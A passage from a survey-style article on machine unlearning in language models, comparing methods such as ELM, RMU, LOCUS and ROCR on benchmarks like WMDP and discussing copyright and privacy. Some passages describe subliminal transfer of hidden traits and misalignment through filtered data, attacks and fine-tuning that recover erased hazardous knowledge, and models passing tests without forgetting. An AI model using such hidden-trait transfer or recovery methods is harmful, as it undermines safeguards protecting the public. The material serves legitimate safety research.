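$$\frac{P(c_+\mid x_{<t},x_t)}{P(c_-\mid x_{<t},x_t)}=\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{P(c_+\mid x_{<t})}{P(c_-\mid x_{<t})}$$

The last fraction is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. ELM multiplies the original distribution by what remains, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the erasure:

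$$P^{\mathrm{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose the target is Harry Potter and the text so far is "The name of Harry's owl is". The probabilities below are invented, and the model has only three options.

| Next token | Original | After the expert prefix | After the novice prefix | Novice ÷ expert | Erased, η = 1 | Erased, η = 2 |
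|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Snowy | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Max | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

At η = 1, the three products are 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40, 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.375. Dividing each by their sum, 1.525, gives the erased probabilities. The right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.26, and plausible wrong names take its place.

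ELM then trains the model to match this distribution on texts about the target, and to match its original distribution on a retain set. For smaller models, Gandikota's team add a term that keeps the output fluent. ELM trains only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights, in a few early layers. It still needs a forget set, which in the Harry Potter experiment was 3,000 excerpts from the novels, but uses it as a sample of the subject rather than as the thing to delete.

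The strength η also affects what counts as part of the concept. Both an expert and a novice might know that Harry is a wizard, so the ratio for "wizard" could be as high as 0.99. At η = 1, the word would lose almost no probability relative to a token with a ratio of 1. Gandikota's team used η = 500, which would reduce that relative probability to about 0.7% of its original value (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Taken literally, the formula at that strength would also put almost all the probability on "Max" in the example, the name with the lowest probability under the original model. The trained model need not match this target exactly, but what the definition covers depends much more on the choice of η than the word "classify" suggests.

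The main tests were the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge. The last column measures how poorly another language model predicts the unlearned model's answers about the erased topic, so lower scores usually mean more fluent text.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
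| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU remove the target knowledge about equally well, but ELM leaves the model's output more readable. On Llama, ELM removes much more of it than RMU and preserves more general knowledge, but the model's output is less fluent. On multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, ELM lowered a Llama 2 model's score from 66.4% to 38.3%. The model that Eldan and Russinovich released still scored 58.6%, although its familiarity score on their prompts had fallen almost to zero.

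The retain set does much to mark the concept's boundary. Without it, Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 23.6, no better than guessing. Even with it, Gandikota and colleagues report some loss on neighbouring subjects. In one example they print, the unlearned model is asked how a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus contributes to cancer, and its reply turns to computer viruses and video games. The question comes from the WMDP benchmark, though it reads like ordinary medical biology.

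Further training on the forget texts also brought back some of the knowledge, raising Zephyr's biosecurity score from 29.7% to 42.2%, still well below the original 64.4%. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar test of RMU on a Gemma model. Accuracy on the erased concepts returned to 56%, but only to 47% when the edit also covered the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. If the concept is whatever the model can recognise, changing a few layers may leave part of it in place.

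### A concept as an internal representation

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe a failure they call form-dependent bias, in which a model may no longer answer "When was Stephen King born?" but still pick 1947 from a list. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people, with questions in four forms. The table gives the percentage by which each method lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama 3 8B Instruct. "Refusal training" teaches the model to say it doesn't know, and "redirection" is their own method.

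| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out letter by letter | Direct question about other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Refusal training | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Redirection | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 3.5 |

Refusal training works best on direct questions, the form used in training, but it also strongly affects how the model answers direct questions about other people. Ye's team conclude that the model has partly learned to refuse a type of question. Gradient ascent and NPO carry over well to fill-in-the-blank questions but poorly to the last two forms. The team attribute this to the methods suppressing particular tokens, such as "1947", but not the letter "A" that stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

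The multiple-choice figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model with no knowledge of the answer would still give the correct letter a fair probability. That can't explain the results for spelled-out answers, which test the same facts as the direct questions. On a Mistral model, NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.5%, but most of that was general damage, since it also lowered the same score for other people by 71.6%.

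Ye's team argue that the four forms share the model's internal representation of Stephen King. Their method, Rank-one Concept Redirection (ROCR), uses a three-step edit to change this representation into that of someone else, such as Donald Trump. It relies on earlier findings that a model gathers information about a person at the last token of the name, where a feed-forward layer then adds what it has stored about them.

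1. Run five sentences that contain "Stephen King" through the model and average the activations inside one feed-forward layer at the last token of the name. This average, *k_f*, works as a key that identifies King.
2. Compute the output that the layer should give for that key: *v_r* = *v_f* + (*h_t* − *h_f*). Here *v_f* is the layer's current output for King, and *h_f* and *h_t* are the model's internal states for King and Trump.
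3. Change one weight matrix so that *k_f* produces *v_r*, while restricting the change to directions that leave the outputs for a large sample of other inputs alone. The sample comes from 100,000 Wikipedia entries.

The edit is computed with a formula, so it needs no training and takes about 21 seconds. When asked for Stephen King's first published novel, the edited model names *The Art of the Deal*. When asked where King's family settled when he was 11, it answers Queens and describes King as "later known as Donald Trump".

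Ye's team praise these answers as natural, but they are false statements about a real person, which a model trained without data about King would have no reason to make. Somebody who asks a model to forget them might well object to receiving another person's biography. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) seems to take a better approach, moving the target's representation towards those of entities the model doesn't know. But its method identifies the target through the training texts that mention it, and the paper acknowledges that this may miss texts that refer to the target only implicitly.

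ROCR forgets more than the other methods on all four forms in the table, but its results range from 71.5% to 24.5%, so it does not achieve the form-independence in the paper's title. Ye's team also judge forgetting by the model's outputs alone, whereas *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) also checks the hidden states for latent traces of the subject.

Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024), in *CODEUNLEARN*, tried to build models in which concepts are easier to find. They trained a small English-to-French translation model with a "codebook" of 25,000 vectors. At one layer, the model replaces each activation with a combination of the eight most similar codes. To find the codes for "love", they copied sentences containing the word and replaced it in the copies with an unrelated word. They then deleted the codes that were significantly more active in the originals.

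Deleting 207 codes removed all of the improvement in translation quality that training had produced on sentences about love, and 38% of the improvement on other sentences. For the name Julien, a character in the training texts, deletion removed all of the improvement on the target and 66% of it elsewhere. In one example, "M. Rochester" replaced Julien as the narrator in "Julien resumed his narrative". Deleting "love" also made translations of sentences with "like" worse. The team welcomes this as a sign that they removed a concept rather than a word. A user who wanted only "love" removed would call it over-forgetting, and examining the codes can't settle which view is right.

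### A fact about two people

Suppose someone asks a developer to make a model forget Henry VIII, and a user then asks who Mary I's father was.

Under Concept Unlearning, a model that has unlearned Henry VIII must not name him when asked who Mary I's father was. That answer would state the triplet (Mary I, father, Henry VIII), and the definition includes triplets in which the target is the object. The algorithm is narrower than the definition because it forces every generated triplet to begin with the target's name. At best it would find (Henry VIII, child, Mary I) and train on sentences that lead from Henry to Mary. Whether the model also forgets the link from Mary to Henry depends on how far the effect of that training spreads.

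What ELM removes depends on its two prefixes. If "Henry VIII" is clearly less likely after "written by a novice on Henry VIII" than after the expert version, ELM should remove the answer. But Mary's parentage is famous, so the answer may be about as likely after either prefix. The developer could also write the prefixes about Tudor history instead, which might change which facts ELM removes.

Redirection would probably leave the answer intact, because the edit is triggered by the representation of Henry's name in the prompt, and this question names only Mary. If the user asked for the name of Henry VIII's elder daughter instead, the edit would take effect, and the model would answer as though the question were about his replacement. The prediction for questions that don't name the target follows from how the method works, but the sample questions that Ye's team print don't test it, since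 they all name the target.

None of these definitions accounts for Mary's interests. Her parentage is also a fact about her, and nobody asked the model to forget her. *Consistency-Aware Editing* resolves the conflict by defining the retained knowledge as everything except the facts about the target, so the identity of Mary's father is removed too. That matters more when both people are private individuals, for instance a divorced couple where only one wants to be forgotten. Qiu and colleagues cite such connections between entities as one reason these requests are much harder than requests to forget a text.

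### Harmful and harmless uses

Knowledge of a subject such as cybersecurity serves both attackers and defenders. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, therefore oppose removing such concepts entirely. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, and each pair contains one harmful and one benign use of a concept. They first trained models on both kinds of text, then tried to make the models forget only the harmful ones.

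In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss cut the overlap between the model's continuations and the harmful texts from 0.63 to 0.11. It also cut the overlap for the benign texts from 0.67 to 0.18, although the retain loss was meant to protect them. Kale and Harris describe their aim as unlearning "at the level of concepts", but they want to remove a harmful way of using the concept, and they judge success partly by how the model responds to harmful and benign requests.

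## The view that the target is a behaviour

A model harms people through its output, such as an insult or a working cyberattack, and the victim has little reason to care which document the model learned it from. On this view, an unlearning request should name something the model does or can do, and the developer should judge success by testing for it. Such a test needs only prompts and a way of scoring the answers, so it works even when the developer has lost the training data or never had it. Some behaviours, perhaps including social bias, may also not come from any sentence that a person could identify by reading the data, so a developer who could only delete passages would not know which ones to delete.

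### Unlearning from bad examples

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply this idea to language models. Their forget set pairs bad prompts with bad answers, which a developer can collect from user complaints or by prompting the model to produce them. Neither the prompts nor the answers have to come from the training data, because the examples represent something general, such as harmfulness. Yao, Xu and Liu also judge the model by its answers rather than by comparing it with a model retrained without the forget set.

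The update combines three losses. The first is gradient ascent on the bad answers. The second trains the model to answer bad prompts with unrelated text, and the third penalises it for departing from the original model on normal prompts.

A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model originally gave harmful answers to 54% of the bad prompts. Unlearning without the second loss cut this to 2%. On similar prompts left out of the unlearning, the rate fell from 51.5% to 1%. Across the models Yao's team tried, most of the new outputs were blank or nonsensical. The team accept this because a model can't learn from bad examples what a good answer looks like. They argue that a developer who can't afford to pay people to write good answers should first stop the bad ones.

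One of their observations supports testing behaviour directly. A smaller model still gave harmful answers after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, even though its loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, which would normally suggest that it had unlearned them. It stopped giving harmful answers only after about 1,000 batches.

### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Hazardous knowledge was harder to remove. When Li and colleagues applied Yao's method to the Zephyr-7B model, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, dropped from 7.33 to 1.00.

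WMDP tests what a model knows without requiring it to do anything dangerous. Li's team sort knowledge into three levels. Unlearning should preserve general knowledge, such as what ransomware is. The questions test expert knowledge that could contribute to an attack, such as how to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. The team left the most dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making smallpox, out of the benchmark, but they expect a model that loses the expert knowledge to lose much of this knowledge too.

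"The WMDP Benchmark" compared models' scores on its public questions with their scores on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. The scores were about the same, both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can't help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

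The table gives the main results for biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The first two rows are for CUT, the early version of RMU, which moves activations from "expert" towards "novice" rather than towards a random vector. The RMU figures come from *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Method | Biosecurity, before | Biosecurity, after | General knowledge (MMLU), before | MMLU, after |
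|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 | 30.9 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 63.8 | 59.7 |

The Llama 3 result is much better than the 46.2% that Gandikota and colleagues reported for RMU on the same model. Zhu's team tried many settings and averaged the best three, so tuning may explain the difference.

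Zhu and colleagues also show that a developer may need only the name of a subject to create a forget set. Given the word "biosecurity", GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into ten areas and wrote textbook chapters for readers from elementary school to PhD level. On Mistral, RMU reached 30.9% with these chapters, the same as with the experts' forget set. On Llama 3 it reached only 49.2%, so the generated chapters are not a dependable substitute.

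The effect of RMU extends beyond multiple-choice questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt found to make the model produce it. For biosecurity, the median ratio fell from 2.50 to 1.25 after RMU, so extracting the same text took a prompt about twice as long.

### Finding a capability inside the model

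RMU changes the activations at a layer that the developer chooses. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) instead try to find the parts of the model that support a capability before changing anything. Their method, LOCUS, has three stages.

The first stage uses pairs of questions. Each hazardous question *x_h* has a benign partner *x_b* on the same topic and in a similar form. LOCUS copies activations from one question to the other at each component *l* and scores the effect:

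$$C_l=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_h)-s(x_h;\,h_l^{h}\leftarrow h_l^{b})\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_b;\,h_l^{b}\leftarrow h_l^{h})-s(x_b)\big]$$

Here *s* is the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the other options, and the arrow means that one set of activations replaces the other. The first term is large if the model does worse on hazardous questions without the component's usual activations. The second is large if adding those activations to a benign question raises the score. Das and Roy set β to 1, which weights the two terms equally. They keep the highest-scoring 20% of components, first among whole layers and then among smaller and smaller parts.

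In the second stage, LOCUS looks at how the activations differ within each pair and finds the few directions that account for most of the difference. These form the columns of *V_h*. It finds another set, *V_u*, that matters for ordinary text, and then edits the weight matrix *W*:

$$Q=\mathrm{orth}\big[(I-V_uV_u^{\top})V_h\big],\qquad W'=W(I-\lambda QQ^{\top})$$

The left-hand formula subtracts from the hazardous directions whatever they share with the ordinary ones, then converts the remainder into a set of perpendicular directions. The right-hand formula makes the component less sensitive to those directions, and completely insensitive to them at λ = 1.

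In the last stage, LOCUS trains the model further for 100 steps against the hazardous answers, changing only about 1% of the parameters in the selected components. It also removes from each update the directions that most affect performance on ordinary text. This limits the damage to that performance but can't rule it out, because the estimates of those directions are imperfect.

Das and Roy trained the Qwen3-8B model to unlearn each hazardous subject separately. "Usefulness" here means the average share of its original performance that the model keeps on five general tests.

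| Subject unlearned | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 100 |
| Biosecurity | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 | 96.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 | 95.9 |
| Chemistry | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 | 96.1 |

The method is selective, since each edit barely affects the other two subjects, but removal is incomplete, since the target scores remain well above 25%. Gradient ascent removed about as much, and Das and Roy put the model's remaining usefulness at 87.4%. That figure seems too high, because the model kept only 83% to 86% on the four accuracy tests behind the average and did much worse on the fifth test. LOCUS's advantage is therefore probably larger than they report.

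The knowledge was still in the models, however. When Das and Roy fine-tuned the unlearned models on 100 biosecurity examples, accuracy rose to 44.5% for LOCUS and 61.0% for gradient ascent after 25 steps, and to 58.4% and 64.5% after 100 steps. The original model scored 64.8%. LOCUS slowed the recovery, but about three quarters of the lost accuracy still returned. Das and Roy therefore claim that LOCUS makes the knowledge harder to recover, not that it deletes it permanently.

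### A behaviour with no sentence behind it

A developer could at least list papers that teach hazardous biology. Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, suggest that some behaviours have no such source. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
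3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest and ask for its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that Cloud's student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Broad misalignment also passed from teacher to student through number data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed 23–38% of this data.

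Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass a preference to student models through ordinary sentences. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that favoured a particular animal, paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of the teacher that favoured dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The figure for eagles was 11.1 points. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased insults about its favoured animal, the preference still passed to the students, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

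The later paper *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model and extended it to politicians. A student of a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a control student. But the effect was inconsistent. Students chose some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect.

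*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect depends on training with low-rank adapters and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. One Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The claim covers only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

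The student can acquire the trait without text written by the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes its own text and a judge model with the hidden trait only scores it. The judge's rankings can still pass on the trait, though the experiments detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

Students acquired the trait even though the filters had removed the text that mentioned it. Deleting the sentences about a behaviour and retraining therefore may not remove the behaviour. Reading the remaining data may not reveal it either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda-preferring teacher's numbers from a neutral model's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

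But deletion can still work if the developer removes all of the biased teacher's output. Students of a neutral teacher did not acquire the preference, so retraining without that output should remove it. Gisler's team suggest keeping records of which model produced which data. Nief and colleagues cite a finding that the trait is transmitted through the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions, and that masking those tokens during training eliminates the effect. A developer with access to both models might therefore be able to find the responsible text, though not by its meaning. Defenders of the text view can fairly say that such text is still a forget set.

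These experiments also filter data before training rather than trying to unlearn the trait afterwards. They study fine-tuning, mostly between copies of the same model, so they are weak evidence about behaviours a model learns from billions of web pages.

### Passing the test without forgetting

The behaviour view defines its target only by the tests, and a model can pass many tests without forgetting anything. Yao and colleagues, who try to stop a model from giving false answers, acknowledge that the model need only learn which questions to avoid, not what is true. They also found that when the forget set and the retain set have different formats, the model may learn to respond to the format alone.

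The same problem affects WMDP. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs and leaves every weight unchanged. The method lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47% and its MMLU score only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Those results are close to CUT's, but switching off the redirection restores the original model. *ICCU* (2026), which uses refusal rules for unlearning, describes WMDP as a test of whether a model can be kept from disclosing dangerous information.

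A defender can answer that the tests should be harder. Li's team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and after CUT the probes did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that broke the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps had not broken the unlearned one after 2,500, though the team tried only one prompt per subject. This is much better evidence than a multiple-choice score, because probes should still find the right answer in a model that merely declined to give it.

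A failed probe doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. Probes scored about 31.5% on LOCUS's biosecurity model, close to guessing, compared with about 68% on a model unlearned by gradient ascent. Yet fine-tuning on 100 examples restored most of the accuracy LOCUS had removed. That seems too few to teach a model biosecurity, so much of the knowledge was probably still there. To confirm this, a tester would have to fine-tune a model that had never learned the subject on the same examples. That model is a retraining reference, which defining the target as a behaviour was meant to avoid.

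### Where a capability ends

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has legitimate uses, so the experts who write the tests have to decide where the hazard begins. WMDP has 345 questions on viral vectors, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Li and colleagues include them because they think wide access to this information would do the public little good and could do harm. Other experts might reasonably disagree. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability.

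Algorithms also remove more than the experts intend. CUT removed introductory virology and computer security, which Li's team wanted to keep. The team had collected retain sets for biology and computing, but used general Wikipedia text because CUT worked better with it, so nothing specifically protected the neighbouring subjects. When Zhu's team used RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from Mistral, the model's score on college medicine fell from 57.8% to 44.3%. When they removed cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3, its score on MMLU's computer security questions was 25.0%, the same as random guessing.

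The benchmark itself can reward this. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions not to test dangerous knowledge. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge would guess on the other 108 and should do as well as before on these 20. For a model that starts at 58%, the ideal score is then about

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx0.30$$

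The same calculation for Zephyr, which starts at 42.9%, gives about 28%. CUT lowered Zephyr's score to 24.9%, below the calculated figure, which probably means that the model lost some harmless knowledge as well.

LOCUS uses matched pairs of questions to define the boundary between what to remove and what to keep. A language model rewrites each hazardous question to remove the harmful aim but keep the topic. This at least makes the boundary explicit, but Das and Roy checked only a 10% sample by hand. Their tests of what the model retained after unlearning cover broad abilities and the other hazardous subjects, so it's unclear how well it retained ordinary virology.

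Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. This policy is sensible, but it implies that whether the knowledge is dangerous depends partly on who is asking. A developer can't build that distinction into a single set of weights by choosing better forget examples.

### When refusal is enough

If the complaint is that a model insults people or recites a novel, it is enough for the model to refuse reliably. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the first Harry Potter book, and 81% of their attempts to extract its text then succeeded. After unlearning, none succeeded, and the model repeated a single character instead. This output is useless to a reader but gives the copyright holder what they asked for, whether or not the result counts as unlearning.

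Hazardous knowledge is a harder case, because one successful extraction could have serious consequences. Refusal may still be adequate when a company runs the model on its own servers, controls any fine-tuning and can block suspicious users. But people regularly find prompts that bypass refusals, which is why Li's team turned to unlearning. If the company publishes the weights, users can also fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not prevent relearning through such fine-tuning, and LOCUS only delays it.

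## The view that the purpose decides the target

Whether refusal is enough depends on the complaint, and some researchers conclude that the choice of target should depend on it too. On this view, the developer should identify the purpose of the request, which may come from a law, a policy or a person, before deciding whether to remove training data, suppress outputs or act outside the model.

Bogen and colleagues make the fullest case for this position. Their team of more than 30 includes lawyers and policy researchers. A shorter version of their paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They object to treating removal and suppression as interchangeable, which leads people to expect one technique to satisfy privacy law, copyright law and safety policy.

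### Observed and latent information

The argument starts by distinguishing two kinds of information. Observed information is data that the model processes during training. If the training data includes the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", then both the sentence and the number in it are observed information.

Latent information is absent from the training data, but someone can extract it from the trained model. Suppose one training document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may output that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. That claim could be false, since Carlos might join by video call, but it is still latent information.

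Bogen and colleagues use the term "higher-order concepts" for more elaborate combinations, such as Spiderman, toxicity or the ability to reason mathematically. They admit that the line between a simple deduction and a concept is somewhat arbitrary. The distinction between observed and latent information matters more, because a developer can search a dataset for a sentence and delete it before training, but no search will find a deduction. Removal therefore works only on observed information, and for latent information the developer has to rely on suppression, which comes with no guarantee.

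In these terms, the text view mostly targets observed information, while the concept and behaviour views mostly target latent information.

### Five mismatches

Bogen's team describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods can do. The first is that suppression can't replace removal. If a law requires a company to take a record out of its training data, the company can't comply by hiding the record with a filter, because the record still influences the model's parameters.

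Removing information from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't output it. A developer could delete every copy of a person's phone number and retrain, and the new model might still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This example is rather weak, since a model with no record of that person would very rarely produce the number by chance.

Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman that it can find. Photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween may remain, and the model can learn from those. The developer could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it would remove far more than anyone asked for, and nothing in the request determines where to stop.

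The problem already occurs in CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Its training data therefore contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs of him, from places such as Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court might well consider too similar to Disney's.

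The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which can reveal sensitive information about a person even if the model wasn't trained on that person's data. For example, a developer might retrain a model without a patient's data but keep data on many similar people. If a user then entered the patient's address and demographic details, the model could combine these with what it learned from the others to infer the patient's state of health.

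Fourth, people can put a harmless answer to harmful use. Last, unlearning has side effects. For example, Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of medical knowledge after removing biosecurity knowledge.

### Methods that intend removal

If the purpose calls for removal, the developer needs a method that achieves it. *SoK* classes gradient ascent, its variants such as NPO, and task arithmetic as removal-intended. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original. The suppression-intended methods are more varied and include training a model to refuse or to give wrong answers, adding instructions to the prompt, redirecting activations as RMU does, and adjusting the output probabilities.

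The survey then presents evidence that methods intended to remove information often only suppress it. In one experiment, researchers compared a model's internal representations of TOFU examples that were forgotten, retained or never seen. After gradient ascent, the retained and never-seen examples were still close together, but the forgotten ones had moved far from both. If the model had lost the forgotten text, its representations of that text should have resembled those of text it had never seen. Instead, the model seems to detect the forgotten text and respond as if it had never seen it. In line with this, putting a forgotten question next to a retained one made the model fail at the retained one too.

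Attacks also suggest that models can retain hidden knowledge after unlearning. One team recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings of text to the questions. But attacks that optimise the numerical inputs directly, rather than words, can make a model produce text it has never seen, so their success is not necessarily evidence of hidden knowledge.

A developer who chooses removal for legal reasons therefore can't rely on a method's intention, which leaves only the costly option of retraining.

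### Copyright

US copyright protects an author's expression, such as a paragraph or an image, but not the facts or ideas in it. A newspaper can object when a model reproduces its article, but copyright doesn't let it stop the model from describing the same events. Unlearning to address such a complaint should therefore not target all the model's information about the events.

Suppressing only the infringing outputs is also hard. Courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and nobody has reduced that judgement to a formula an algorithm could apply. The law also allows some copying as fair use, including many parodies. Bogen and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can distinguish fair use from infringement, partly because the answer depends on what the user does with the output. Suppression also doesn't remove the character from the whole system, because a filter needs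 information about Spiderman to detect and block him.

They also consider using unlearning as evidence in court. A company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model produces much the same image, and argue that the work didn't cause the output. They reject this argument because other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data. A plaintiff who shows that the retrained model produces a different image has a better argument, but not a conclusive one, because two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs.

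Courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work without permission is itself lawful. Bogen and colleagues say that in the most similar earlier cases, courts treated intermediate copies made to generate new outputs as fair use. But on 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld a decision that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Ross had used material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, a legal database, to develop an AI search tool.

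The Third Circuit's decision for Thomson Reuters was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The court emphasised that the case did not concern generative AI, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending AI cases very soon (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders and so has a stake in the outcome. Two trial-court decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, also leave the question open because each depended on its own facts (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

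Whether the training was fair use could change the target of unlearning. If it was, the copyright holder can complain only about outputs, and reliable suppression would meet the complaint. If the training infringed copyright, suppression does not remedy the infringement, and the copyright holder has grounds to ask for removal.

### Privacy

"Protect my privacy" can also be a request for several different things. The table applies the reasoning of Bogen and colleagues to four complaints.

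| Complaint | Suitable target | Problem with the obvious alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained on my data without my consent | The training data | A filter leaves the data's influence in the model |
| The model gives users my address | Outputs that contain the address | Retraining may miss copies of it |
| The system guessed that I am ill and stored the guess | The stored record | The guess was never in the training data |
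| The model could guess that I am ill if a user described me | Outputs that contain such guesses | There is no record to delete |

The first complaint seems to suit removal best, but the developer still has to decide what counts as the person's data. A request to delete someone's pictures might cover only portraits, or also family photographs, or even street scenes with the person in the background. The third complaint hardly involves unlearning, because the company can delete an entry in an ordinary database. According to Bogen's team, California's regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone.

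Suppression has a legal precedent of sorts. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when people ask Google to remove links from the results of a search for their name, it must hide those links on the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not necessarily delete the underlying data. By analogy, a court might accept a model that no longer reveals personal information, depending on how hard that information is to extract.

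The remedies can also conflict. To block an address, a filter may need a copy of it, which a deletion request requires the company to destroy. Facebook once faced a similar problem. To have the company find and remove intimate images shared without their consent, victims had to upload the images to another Facebook tool.

### Safety

Some training data is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and a developer can reasonably leave it out. But much of the danger comes from what a model could derive from ordinary knowledge. A model could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and few people would want a model without that knowledge.

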